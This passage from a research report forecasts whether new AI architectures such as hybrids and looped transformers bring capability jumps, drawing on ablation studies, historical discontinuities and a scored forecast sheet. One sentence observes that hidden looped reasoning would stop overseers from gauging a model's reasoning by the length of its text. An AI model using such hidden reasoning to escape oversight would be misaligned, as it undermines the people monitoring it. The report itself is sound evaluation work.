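A forecast based on loss alone would have underestimated the hybrid on MMLU and overestimated it on code, and no single curve from loss to scores could have predicted both results. The hybrid matched the old model's loss with 35% fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49% fewer, so it reached the old MMLU score before the old loss. These savings correspond to efficiency gains of about 1.5x and 2x. On code, the hybrid scored lower than the old model at the end of the main phase despite its lower loss.

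A forecast based only on what the hybrid can newly represent would have been no more accurate. The theory gave the strongest reason to expect gains on tasks that resemble running a program. After mid-training, the largest gain was 6.5 points on MMLU Pro, and scores on the two programming tests barely changed. Writing a program is different from tracking its variables by hand, so these results don't directly refute the theory. But they do show that evaluators shouldn't assume a test measures state tracking just because it involves code.

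The long-text results show how the effect of a change in method can be mistaken for an effect of architecture. RULER tests whether a model can find and use information in texts of different lengths. Olmo 3's developers prepared it for long texts with YaRN, which adjusts how attention encodes each token's position. Merrill and colleagues tried YaRN on the hybrid, and also tried DroPE, which removes that encoding after mid-training.

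| Text length in tokens | Olmo 3 with YaRN | Hybrid with YaRN | Hybrid with DroPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 95.8 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| 64,000 | 70.9 | 76.9 | 85.0 |

At 64,000 tokens, the full gain is 14.1 points, but only 6.0 of them appear when both models use YaRN. The other 8.1 came with the switch to DroPE. There is no result for Olmo 3 with DroPE, so these scores don't show whether a transformer would have gained as much. Merrill and colleagues suspect that DroPE suits hybrids because the recurrent layers already keep track of token order. If so, much of the 8.1-point gain depends on combining DroPE with the hybrid architecture.

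Even the 6.0 points may not be due entirely to the architecture, because Merrill and colleagues also doubled the batch size in mid-training and used slightly different data. The attention layers they replaced attended to only the most recent 4,096 tokens, so the result doesn't show that the hybrid would beat a transformer with full attention in every layer.

### Making the forecast

An evaluator who expects different effects on different abilities needs a forecast for each ability:

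1. List the abilities that the task requires, and mark those that depend on the operation that changed.
2. For the unmarked abilities, shift the old architecture's score curve by the measured efficiency gain.
3. For the marked ones, measure small versions of the new architecture, using partial credit or hints if they score near zero.
4. Combine the results into a range for the whole task, and check the method on a larger model left out of the fit.

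Suppose a task requires finding an entry in a long log, working out who has access to a file after many changes, and writing a short script. If the old model's reliability on these parts is 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, and errors are independent, it completes 22% of such tasks. Under the earlier assumption about compute and loss, a uniform efficiency gain of 1.5 would raise that only to about 26%. But evaluators might estimate from small-scale tests that the new architecture's reliability is 0.6 to 0.95 at tracking the changes and 0.80 to 0.85 at writing the script. They would then forecast that it completes 43% to 73% of tasks. The gain would be much smaller if the model could write down every change as it went.

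The interval has to reflect how far off such forecasts usually are. The median error for hinted forecasts was 4.3 points, so a margin of 4.3 points would be too narrow about half the time. If the errors followed a normal distribution, a 95% interval would need to be about 12 points either way. Those forecasts covered hard cases in which small models scored near zero, so a narrower interval may be reasonable on a test where the old models already score well. But the forecasts also stayed within one model family, and a new architecture adds uncertainty.

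Evaluators should also choose the test, metric, stage of training, prompts and tools before they see any results. After the main phase, the hybrid was ahead on five of the nine tests in the table and behind on four, so someone who chose the test afterwards could have reported either a clear advance or a step back. Wei and colleagues report that asking models to write out their reasoning beat direct answers only at about 10²³ operations, so a technique that doesn't help the small versions may still belong in the plan for testing the large one.

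## Checking past jumps and how often architecture caused them

Before testing an architectural change, an evaluator needs a prior, an estimate of how likely such a change is to bring a large gain. A gain is large if the old architecture would need at least ten times as much compute to match the new model, or if an ability goes from near chance to reliable. Past changes provide a rough prior, though people mostly write about the ones that worked. Past jumps can also show how often architecture was the cause.

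### Jumps in other technologies

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarizes a search by AI Impacts for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of Atlantic crossings. To count as large and robust, a jump had to add over 100 years of progress at the earlier rate and stand out clearly from the past trend. Ten events qualified. One was the arrival of nuclear weapons, the first of which were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same amount of TNT. Over about a thousand years before that, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful.

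At least one such jump occurred in 32% of the trends, but that figure covers each trend's whole recorded history, which can be thousands of years. The average rate was 0.1% per trend per year, or 1.4% of new data points. Even these rates are probably too high for a typical technology, because AI Impacts looked for trends that people suspected of being discontinuous and paid bounties for examples. Grace treats the 32% as an upper bound at best.

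The number of large jumps depended heavily on what was measured. Sixteen of the trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and averaged two large jumps each. The other 22 averaged 0.3. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram, but not clearly per dollar. Evaluators should therefore expect scores on narrow tests to jump more often than a model's overall usefulness.

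A threshold of 100 years of progress also works poorly for AI. If a measure doubles every year, 100 years of progress is a factor of about 10³⁰, which no architecture could deliver. Jumps large enough to matter to evaluators could therefore still happen even if 100-year jumps are rare.

Some of the jumps were foreseeable. Early aeroplanes were about as fast as ocean liners but could not cross the Atlantic. By 1919, when they had the range to cross, they were around four times as fast as the record liner, so the record speed for crossing the ocean jumped. Grace argues that people could have predicted the similar jump that intercontinental missiles caused by watching rockets improve. Small versions of a new architecture can give the same kind of warning.

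M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used a much lower threshold. They studied about 1.74 million electronic components from two distributors' catalogues and counted an advance whenever the best products improved by more than about 26% between observations. In 29 hand-picked capabilities, 78% of the episodes of rapid advance lasted a single year. This figure describes only how long advances last once they happen, not the chance of a jump.

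Their broader sample gives a better rate, with 270 advances in 2,449 yearly observations, or 11%. The sample included only capabilities that had changed by a minimum amount over their history, which excluded the flattest trends. Of the 661 candidates with enough data, 105 did not meet this requirement. If the sample had included such candidates in proportion and none had advanced, the rate would have been about 9%. Most of the 270 advances would also be too small to count as large here.

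M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to predict the advances. Adding 20 indicators, such as competition between manufacturers, to four measures of past progress made the forecasts worse, so more indicators are not necessarily better when jumps are rare. When the larger model's forecast was a 30% to 40% chance of an advance, one followed only 10% of the time.

### How often changes to the transformer help

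In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues reimplemented dozens of published changes to the transformer in one codebase. They trained each variant on the same data and, with few exceptions, with the same settings as a baseline with 223 million weights. Only 15 of the 51 variants they reported finished with a lower loss than the baseline.

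The gains were also small. Training the baseline for eight times as many steps lowered its loss by 0.34, from 2.18 to 1.84. The best variant, a mixture-of-experts model with five times as many weights, finished with a loss 0.08 below the baseline's. The best variant with no extra weights, which changed the activation function, finished 0.05 below it.

Most of the changes that helped were minor, added weights or computation, or came from the codebase that Narang and colleagues used. The last group suggests that some gains depend on implementation details. Errors in reimplementing the changes are a less likely explanation, because six of the twelve teams they contacted replied, and all six confirmed that the new versions were correct.

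Fixed settings may have been unfair to some designs. Narang and colleagues checked this for the Universal Transformer, a looped transformer, by trying 25 configurations. Only two improved on its original result, and the best had a loss of 2.27, worse than the baseline's 2.18. This is evidence against an easy fix for this design, but they didn't run the same check on the others.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the study on 19 newer changes, using models with 1.2 billion weights. They compared average scores on 12 benchmarks and used three runs of the baseline to estimate random variation. Testing 19 useless changes at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false success 62% of the time, so they applied a stricter threshold. Two changes passed, but one of them failed to train at 3 billion weights with any of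 three random seeds.

The remaining change, a modified attention rule called Softpick, added 0.9 points at the smaller size. Going from 1.2 to 3 billion weights added 1.6 points to the baseline and took about 2.5 times the compute, so gaining 0.9 points that way would take about 1.7 times the compute. The worst change lowered the average by 16 points, although its loss was only 2.4% higher than the baseline's. However, Zhao and colleagues found that all seven promising changes that finished training at 3 billion weights beat the baseline there, so the stricter threshold probably rejected some changes that work.

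Both teams chose changes that had already been published as improvements, so untested ideas probably succeed less often. But a shared recipe handicaps designs that need their own settings or a larger scale. Zhao and colleagues also excluded non-transformer architectures, such as linear RNNs, which are among the changes most likely to add new abilities. Neither study directly tested an ability such as state tracking.

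None of the 70 changes in the two studies came close to a tenfold compute saving. If the changes were independent trials, the true rate of such savings could still be as high as about 4%. Many are closely related, so the actual upper limit is higher.

### Exchanging one factor at a time

When a new system scores far above an old one, an evaluator can group the differences between them into architecture, data, training, inference budget and harness. Testing every combination of these five factors takes 32 runs. The evaluator can start with 12 by testing both complete systems, then adding each new factor to the old system and reverting each factor in the new one, one at a time. If a factor has the same effect in both systems, it probably doesn't interact much with the rest. If the effects differ, the evaluator tests more combinations.

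The ARC-AGI-3 scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol show why the order matters. Astra's two scores date from the same day in September 2026 but come from different harnesses. OpenAI had reported that two settings similar to those in the improved harness tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the benchmark. If those settings had also tripled Sol's score on the standard harness, it would have reached about 23%.

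| | Standard harness | Improved harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 23% (assumed) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Changing the harness first would add about 16 points, and changing the model would then add 77. In the other order, the model adds 55 points and the harness 37. The total is about 92 points either way, but the harness's share is somewhere between 16 and 37 points depending on the order, so no single number is correct. Astra's 99.9% is close to the maximum, which could hide part of the harness's effect. Even with a real figure in the empty cell, the table would not show how much of the model's contribution came from its architecture, because a new model can also have new data and training.

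### AlexNet

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used a network now known as AlexNet to win the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. A program makes an error if the right label is not among its five guesses for a photograph. The winning error rate had been 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet's was 15.3%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%.

A straight line through the two earlier results gives 23.4% for 2012, which puts AlexNet about three and a half years ahead. Grace also counts it as only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Two earlier points were too few to give a meaningful margin of error. Part of the lead came from combining networks. A single network had an error of 18.2%, and averaging five reduced it to 16.4%. The winning entry added two more networks that had trained on extra images.

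AlexNet was a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained such networks on handwritten digits in 1989, so the basic architecture was over 20 years old by 2012. By then, researchers had 1.2 million labelled photographs for training, and two graphics processors could train AlexNet's 60 million weights in five to six days.

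The data alone were not enough, because the other contestants had the same photographs and did not improve on the previous year's winner. Architecture mattered too. Removing one of the middle layers raised the error on the network's first guess by about two percentage points, and a simpler activation function made a small test network learn several times faster. But Krizhevsky and colleagues also reported that without altered copies of the photographs, the network overfitted so badly that they would have had to use a much smaller one.

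No one tested every combination of architecture, data and processors in 2012, so we can't divide the gain precisely among them. The architecture was probably necessary, but its advantage depended on the data and processors. A forecaster who watched only for new architectures would have missed the main changes since 1989, which were in the supply of images and computing power.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

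In each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues reported that their Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) solved 41% of the public evaluation puzzles with only 27 million weights. Its brain-inspired design combines a slow module for planning with a fast one for details. An outer loop feeds the model's working state back in up to 16 times to refine the answer.

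For its size, this looked like an architectural breakthrough. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, measured 32% on hidden puzzles and then replaced or removed parts of the system. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports these results on the public puzzles:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
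| Refine the answer once instead of not at all | 13 points higher |
| Use eight passes through the outer loop instead of one | About twice the score |
| Train with 16 passes but answer with one | Over 15 points higher than training with one |
| Train only on the examples in the evaluation puzzles | 31% instead of 41% |

The two-speed hierarchy therefore contributed little. With one pass, the transformer did as well as HRM, and the gap that appeared with more passes may be partly due to HRM using more compute. The outer loop contributed much more, mainly by improving training. Whether that loop counts as architecture or training is partly a matter of definition.

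HRM also trained on the example pairs from the evaluation puzzles, though not the test answers, and learned a separate code for each puzzle. ARC Prize notes that it cannot attempt a puzzle without such a code. A fairer forecast would therefore start from other systems that train on the puzzle they are solving, one of which scored 21% with no other training data. HRM's score was also not a record, since the best result on ARC-AGI-1 had already risen from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest, according to ARC Prize (2024).

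### The Tiny Recursive Model

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced HRM's two modules with one small network that alternately updates its working notes and a proposed answer. This Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) had at most 7 million weights and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. On a set of difficult Sudoku puzzles, it scored 87.4%, compared with 55.0% for HRM.

Jolicoeur-Martineau reverted seven features of TRM to HRM's versions, one at a time, and tested each change on the Sudoku puzzles. The largest loss came from reverting to HRM's training method, which computes gradients only through the last steps of the recursion instead of through a full cycle. This lowered the score to 56.5% and removed almost all of TRM's improvement over HRM. The seven losses add up to 79 points, but the total improvement was only 32, so the features must interact.

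Keeping notes and answers separate was useful in TRM, but another component could do the same job. Merging them lowered TRM's Sudoku score to 71.9%, which suggested that the model needed the separation. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) describes a merged version in which some parts of the memory change quickly and others slowly, and the model reads its answer only from the slow parts. With the same data, compute and number of weights, this version beat TRM by 3.8 points on Sudoku.

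*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined a released version of TRM that scores 40%. The standard procedure makes 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and takes a vote among the answers. With a single attempt, the model scored 29.25%. With voting, the first recursion step alone gave 38.25%, and later steps raised that to only 40.5%. Giving the model the wrong puzzle code lowered the score to zero.

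These results cover one released version on one benchmark, and recursion may matter more elsewhere. But they show that a small model can score well without the general reasoning ability its name suggests. An evaluator who attributed all 40 points to recursion would have greatly overestimated how well the architecture could handle unfamiliar problems.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models have made a large jump in capability since 2024, and the known changes were mainly in training and inference. But many developers do not publish their architectures, so some of these models may also have new components.

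DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 models describes a cleaner case. DeepSeek trained an existing base model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, without changing the architecture. On the 2024 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised it to 86.7%.

This jump came from training, though it resembles one that a new architecture could cause, because a transformer that writes intermediate steps can solve problems that it cannot solve in one pass. Models had been able to write such steps for years before training taught them to do it well. Evaluators who monitor only architecture would have missed the change.

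### Two expectations about future jumps

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone builds a system that does something extremely well, someone will usually build one that does it slightly worse. If the ability is valuable, many people will already be trying to improve it, so they will have found most of the easy gains. This argument is weaker for abilities that nobody is trying to improve. Grace relied more on the historical record and concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, but still not that common.

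Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could improve very abruptly, gives more weight to the difference between humans and chimpanzees. In a passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he treats the small genetic difference as slight evidence that general intelligence has a critical threshold, like "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". Christiano replies that evolution did not consistently select for the abilities that make humans so powerful, whereas AI developers deliberately pursue valuable abilities.

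Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, expects a new kind of system to replace language models as the route to very powerful AI. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom*, he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers have not yet found. He thinks that once a system based on this core does anything impressive, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further work could make it far more capable than humans. Existing trends would give little warning because they describe language models.

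These views differ most on how long a weak version of the new system will exist and whether people will notice it. The missile example fits part of each view. Rockets improved gradually, but the record for delivering a payload across an ocean jumped when rockets replaced aeroplanes, which would have surprised people who watched only aeroplanes.

The evidence would favour Christiano and Grace if new architectures first appeared as slightly better or cheaper versions of existing ones, several developers reached similar results within months, and forecasts from small models continued to hold for large ones. The modest gains from most transformer changes fit this pattern, but they are weak evidence against Byrnes because he expects the decisive change to come from outside the current approach.

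Yudkowsky's and Byrnes's views would gain support if a small team took a new architecture from poor results to far above the best existing systems with little extra compute. The evidence would be stronger if reverting one component removed most of the gain and the result held on hidden tests. HRM, a brain-inspired model with very few weights from a small lab, initially looked somewhat like this. The ablations and its dependence on puzzle codes made it a poor example, but that is little evidence about whether the next candidate will fail too.

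### A prior for evaluators

The estimates below are judgements based on these records, not results of a formal model.

| Question | Starting estimate | Reasonable range |
|---|---|---|
| Will a randomly chosen published change to the transformer bring a large gain? | 1% | 0.2% to 5% |
| Will at least one architectural change in the whole field bring a large gain in a given year? | 10% | 3% to 25% |
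| Was architecture the main cause of a given jump in a headline score? | 20% | 5% to 50% |

The first estimate is low because none of the 70 transformer changes brought a large compute saving. The second is based on one to three large gains since 2012. The move from the LSTM to the transformer is the clearest case, while skip connections and mixture-of-experts models are arguable. One to three gains in 14 years gives a yearly chance of 7% to 21%, but the estimated range is wider than that because a rate based on so few cases could easily be wrong.

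The third estimate comes from five cases: AlexNet, the transformer, HRM and TRM, reasoning models, and Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. The evidence that architecture was the main cause is good only for the transformer. These cases are famous, and researchers studied some of them because their causes were in doubt, so the true share of jumps caused mainly by architecture could be quite different.

When large gains are rare, even a good test raises many false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 changes would bring a large gain, and that a small-scale test detects 9 of them but also flags 10% of the other 990. Only 9 of its 108 alarms, or 8%, would be real. If a second, equally accurate test made its errors independently, a change flagged by both would have a 45% chance of bringing a large gain.

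An evaluator should start with an estimate well above 1% if the new architecture can perform an operation that the old one provably cannot and the task needs that operation at realistic lengths. This higher estimate should apply only to such tasks, since Olmo Hybrid's gains on general benchmarks were modest.

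## A worked forecast for a model that reuses its layers in a loop

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it gives each output. Researchers trained many such language models in 2025 and 2026, with conflicting results, so looping is a good example for showing the whole forecasting procedure. Suppose a developer plans to train a large looped model in 2027 with 10²⁴ operations. The forecast for this hypothetical model uses real research.

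### How looping adds depth without adding weights

In the planned model, each token goes through four stages:

1. Four ordinary layers turn the token into a list of numbers.
2. A shared block of 10 layers updates the list.
3. The same block runs three more times on its own output, with the result of stage 1 mixed back in each time so that the original text isn't lost.
4. Four more ordinary layers turn the final list into probabilities for the next token.

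Each token therefore passes through 48 layers, but the model stores only 18. If the list has 8,192 numbers, a layer has about 0.8 billion weights. The looped model then has 14.5 billion weights, while an ordinary 48-layer transformer of the same width has 38.7 billion.

Looping saves weights but not computation, because running one block four times takes as many operations as running four different blocks. With 10²⁴ operations, either model could train on about 4.3 trillion tokens. A looped model usually beats an ordinary model with the same number of weights, but it also uses much more compute. To forecast a compute-equivalent gain, the evaluator has to compare models with equal training compute.

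Looping can also make parallel training harder. Developers often split a large model's layers across chips in a pipeline, so each chip works on one batch while the next chip works on the batch before it. If the whole model loops, every batch must return from the last chip to the first, which adds communication and leaves chips idle. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided this by running each layer twice before moving to the next, which kept both runs on the same chip. Their model also stored fewer intermediate results, which left room for larger batches on each chip. As a result, it performed about 1.42 times as many operations per token as an ordinary model in the same time.

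Repeated passes can also make training unstable. If each pass multiplies part of the list by 1.1, that part grows by a factor of about 1.5 after four passes and 4.6 after sixteen. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) found in *Parcae* that an unconstrained looped model trained successfully at only one of five learning rates, while a version that kept the multiplier for each pass below 1 trained successfully at all five.

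Some looped models also learn when to stop looping, and this learning can fail without showing in the loss. *Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov et al., 2026) describes runs in which the model learned to stop after the first pass and then continued training as a plain transformer. Evaluators should therefore ask developers how many passes the model actually uses.

### What the extra depth can compute

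Depth helps with problems that need many steps in sequence. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer with 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers can decide whether a route connects two points in a network of n points. Each round of repeated layers roughly doubles the length of the routes the model can check, so 48 layers are enough for 32,768 points. Under a standard conjecture, no transformer of fixed depth can do this for networks of every size.

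This theorem gives no reason to expect the planned model to do better than an ordinary transformer with the same training compute. An ordinary 48-layer transformer can copy the looped one by giving four of its blocks identical weights, so it can represent everything the looped model can. A looped model can represent more only if it makes more passes on larger problems.

Svete and colleagues studied looped transformers with padding tokens and numerical precision that grows with the input. If the number of passes grows as (log N)^d for an input of N tokens, these models can solve exactly the same problems as threshold circuits of depth (log N)^d. For an input of 1,024 tokens, that means on the order of 10 passes when d is 1 and 100 when d is 2. The planned model always makes four passes, whatever the input length, so it stays in the same class as an ordinary transformer.

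The developer could run the model for more passes than it was trained with, but language models have gained little from this. Prairie and colleagues ran theirs for up to twice as many passes as in training, and improvement levelled off near the number used in training. The model may also fail to learn an algorithm that its depth allows. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) explains that attention can triple the distance covered at each layer, so seven layers could cover 2,187 steps. It adds that transformers learn such a method only with the right data.

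### Looping compared with chain of thought

Looping could also replace some of the reasoning that a model would otherwise write out. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) constructed a model in which L passes per token cut the number of written tokens and the context needed by a factor of L. With four passes, 10,000 written steps would become 2,500. They ran no experiments, and their proof assumes that the model's memory starts with the right values. They conjecture that such hidden steps would be hard to learn because the training text doesn't show them. If a model did learn them, an overseer could no longer use the length of its text to judge how much reasoning it had done.

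Loops also differ in how much information they carry between passes. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (Zhang, 2026) studies loops that keep only a few memory slots and reread the input on every pass. Eight slots, each holding 8,192 16-bit numbers, store about a million bits. A loop that keeps the same number of values for every token in a 32,000-token text stores about 4.2 billion bits.

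Zhang's proof simulates the compressed loop on an ordinary computer, which stores the slots, reads through the input to calculate their new values, and overwrites the old ones. A million passes therefore need no more working memory than one, except for a 20-bit counter. If the slots grow far more slowly than the input, then under a standard conjecture the loop cannot solve some problems that a model can solve by writing out its steps. The limit doesn't apply to the planned model, which keeps a list for every token. But other models announced as "looped" may have this limit, so evaluators need to know what the loop stores.

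### Results at equal training compute

The most direct measurement comes from Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* They trained 116 models with 1, 2, 4 or 8 passes and the same total depth, then fitted

$$L=E+\frac{A}{\left(N_{\text{once}}+r^{\varphi}N_{\text{rec}}\right)^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

This is the scaling law used for Olmo Hybrid, except that it counts the weights used once per token (N_once) separately from those in the shared block (N_rec), which runs r times. A pass through shared weights would be worth as much as a pass through new ones if φ were 1, and repeating the block would add nothing if φ were 0. The measured value of φ is 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

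Four passes are therefore worth about 1.9 separate blocks. By this formula, the planned model would predict text about as well as an ordinary model with 22 billion weights trained on the same text, although training it would take as much compute as training one with 39 billion.

This disadvantage did not shrink in a larger test. With four passes, the looped models' loss was 0.05 to 0.08 higher than ordinary models' at six compute budgets, and 0.061 higher in a run about 20 times as large. If ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 0.3, a difference of 0.061 means a compute-equivalent gain of about 0.63, so an ordinary model could reach the same loss with about 63% of the compute.

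Other designs did better. Richer connections between passes raised φ to 0.65. In *Truncate or Not?* (2026), looped models with 27% to 32% fewer weights came within 0.001 to 0.008 of ordinary ones at three compute budgets. The smaller size would help a developer short of memory, but it does not make training more efficient.

Looping may suit mixture-of-experts models better, because choosing different weights for each token makes the repeated passes less alike. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) found that looped mixture-of-experts models scaled slightly better than ordinary dense transformers, with exponents of 0.077 and 0.076, but worse than mixture-of-experts models without loops. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026), a looped model trained on trillions of tokens matched one about twice its size on two reasoning tests but did worse overall.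 Gao and colleagues claim their model clearly beats an ordinary one with 30 billion weights, but they matched training time instead of operations, so some of the advantage may come from the 42% extra operations.

The best evidence for a gain that grows with scale comes from models that become deeper during training. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) increased the number of loops partway through training and measured a compute-equivalent gain of 1.36 at 10²⁰ operations. Adding new layers instead of loops gave 1.55. A model with neither loops nor added layers gave 1.25 when it included the step that looped models use to rescale the list and mix the input back in. Sharing weights did not improve the exponent by itself, so a developer could get most of this gain without looping.

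The paper also reports that a growing model with 7.4 billion weights matched GPT-3 13B with about 20 times less compute. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so that comparison includes years of other improvements. The gain over a standard transformer with the same recipe was 1.8-fold, and the paper projects a 2.7-fold gain at 10²⁵ operations.

The effect of looping also differs between tasks. Marchenko and colleagues trained a looped model and two ordinary ones on the same data:

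| | Ordinary, 1.4 billion weights | Looped, 1.4 billion weights | Ordinary, 3.9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative training compute | 1 | about 4 | about 2.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 69.1 | 83.3 | 82.8 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 38.6 | 60.6 | 58.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 46.5 | 56.8 | 58.2 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 57.3 | 59.3 | 67.9 |

The larger ordinary model took less compute to train than the looped model, roughly matched it in mathematics, and did better on knowledge and common sense. The looped model does look impressive compared with the smaller ordinary model.

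A developer can also add loops to a finished model. Marchenko and colleagues did this with less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain the original. *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) applies a similar idea to models with up to 30 billion weights. A looped model could therefore appear without a long new training run.

### Two companies' claims

HRM-Text applies the design of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model to ordinary language. Its developers claim that a model with 1 billion weights, trained on 40 billion tokens for about $1,500, competes with open models of 2 to 7 billion weights on reasoning tests. But they trained it on pairs of instructions and answers instead of raw text, which Chen and colleagues point out makes it hard to tell how much looping contributed.

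The experiment by Marchenko and colleagues suggests that the data matter a lot. They used HRM-Text's data mixture for the last 100 billion tokens of training, and the ordinary model with 1.4 billion weights reached 69% on GSM8K without looping. This isn't a direct test of HRM-Text, because their models had already trained on 210 billion other tokens. The looped version reached 83%, so looping may also contribute, though that version used four times the compute.

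The company behind BDH-CQ reports a score of 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1, below the Tiny Recursive Model's 45% and far below the best systems. The company's claim is therefore about lower cost, not a new level of ability. To check it, an independent tester would need to measure what BDH-CQ costs to train and run, then compare it with the cheapest system that reaches the same score. Without such a test, the claim should have little effect on a forecast for a large language model.

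### The forecast sheet

Suppose the developer agrees to train a looped and an ordinary model at each of 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² operations, with the same data and equally thorough tuning. The six runs would take about 2% of the compute planned for the final model.

The probabilities below are illustrative judgements. They leave out one result from 30 October 2026, which serves afterwards as an example of new evidence.

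| Statement | Probability | Test | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Looping brings no useful gain | 50% | The compute-equivalent gain at 10²² operations is below 1.1 | 30 June 2027 |
| 2. The gain grows with scale | 15% | The gain at 10²² is at least 1.5 times the gain at 10²⁰ | 30 June 2027 |
| 3. The final model has a large gain | 1% | Its loss is one that the ordinary models' scaling law predicts only at 10²⁵ operations or more | 31 December 2027 |
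| 4. Looping adds an ability | 20% | At 10²², on programs long enough to hold the ordinary model below 70%, the looped model tracks variables with at least 90% accuracy, without written reasoning | 30 June 2027 |
| 5. Looping weakens knowledge | 65% | At 10²², the ordinary model has the higher average on four question-answering tests that provide no source text | 30 June 2027 |
| 6. Looping helps even with written reasoning | 10% | At 10²², with equal compute per answer, the looped model leads by at least 5 points on a fixed set of mathematics and programming problems | 30 June 2027 |

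For statement 1, the central estimate of the gain is 1.1, with an 80% interval from 0.7 to 1.8. This is between the 0.63 implied by Schwethelm and colleagues and the 1.36 that Chen and colleagues measured. The forecast for statement 3 starts from the 1% base rate for a randomly chosen transformer change. The evidence does not justify raising it, since even the most favourable projection is a gain of 2.7 at 10²⁵ operations. Statement 4 gets a probability of 20% because repeated layers may make a repeated procedure easier to learn, although an ordinary model of equal depth could represent the same method.

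### Updating the sheet after a new result

*UpLoop* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares looped and ordinary models with equal numbers of weights, training tokens and operations. The method starts training with a quarter of the final layers, copies them to make the network deeper, and then uses the compute this saves to loop the middle block. The last two columns below show accuracy on a test that requires following assignments between variables in mathematical notation.

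| Weights | Approximate training compute | UpLoop's lead on 22 tasks (points) | Variables, ordinary | Variables, UpLoop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370 million | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.95 | 28.1% | 34.4% |
| 760 million | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 3.44 | 59.9% | 82.8% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 4.53 | 58.1% | 91.1% |

UpLoop's lead on variables grew from 6 to 23 points between the first two sizes, but its advantage in loss was 0.04 at the smallest size and 0.03 at the largest. The ordinary models' loss fell by 0.35 over the same range, so both differences in loss correspond to a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 1.2 to 1.3. An evaluator who saw only the scores on variables might wrongly conclude that this gain was growing quickly. Those scores are strong evidence about one ability, but they don't support statement 2.

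Bayes' rule turns this into a new probability for statement 4. Suppose the evaluator thinks a result like this was 60% likely if statement 4 is true and 20% likely if it is false. Then

$$P=\frac{0.20\times0.60}{0.20\times0.60+0.80\times0.20}=0.43$$

There are good reasons not to make the forecast higher. The lead on the variables test was the largest of all 22 tasks, so it exaggerates the typical effect. UpLoop also grows during training, whereas the planned model makes four passes from the start. At 370 million weights, a model that looped from the start used 1.20 times as much compute as the ordinary model, and its loss was only 0.02 lower. The ordinary model could have gained about that much from the extra compute alone.

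The evaluator might lower statement 1 to 40% because UpLoop is another controlled comparison with a small gain. They might also raise statement 6 to 12%, because the improvement carried over to mathematics after further training. Statement 5 can stay at 65%, since UpLoop was slightly ahead on knowledge at the two smaller sizes but behind on three of the four tests at the largest size.

### Scoring the forecast

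The Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the statement turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. Lower is better, and giving 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Suppose only statements 4 and 5 turn out to be true:

| Statement | Original | Revised | Outcome | Original penalty | Revised penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
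| 1. No useful gain | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.1600 |
| 2. Growing gain | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| 3. Large gain | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 4. New ability | 0.20 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.6400 | 0.3249 |
| 5. Weaker knowledge | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.1225 | 0.1225 |
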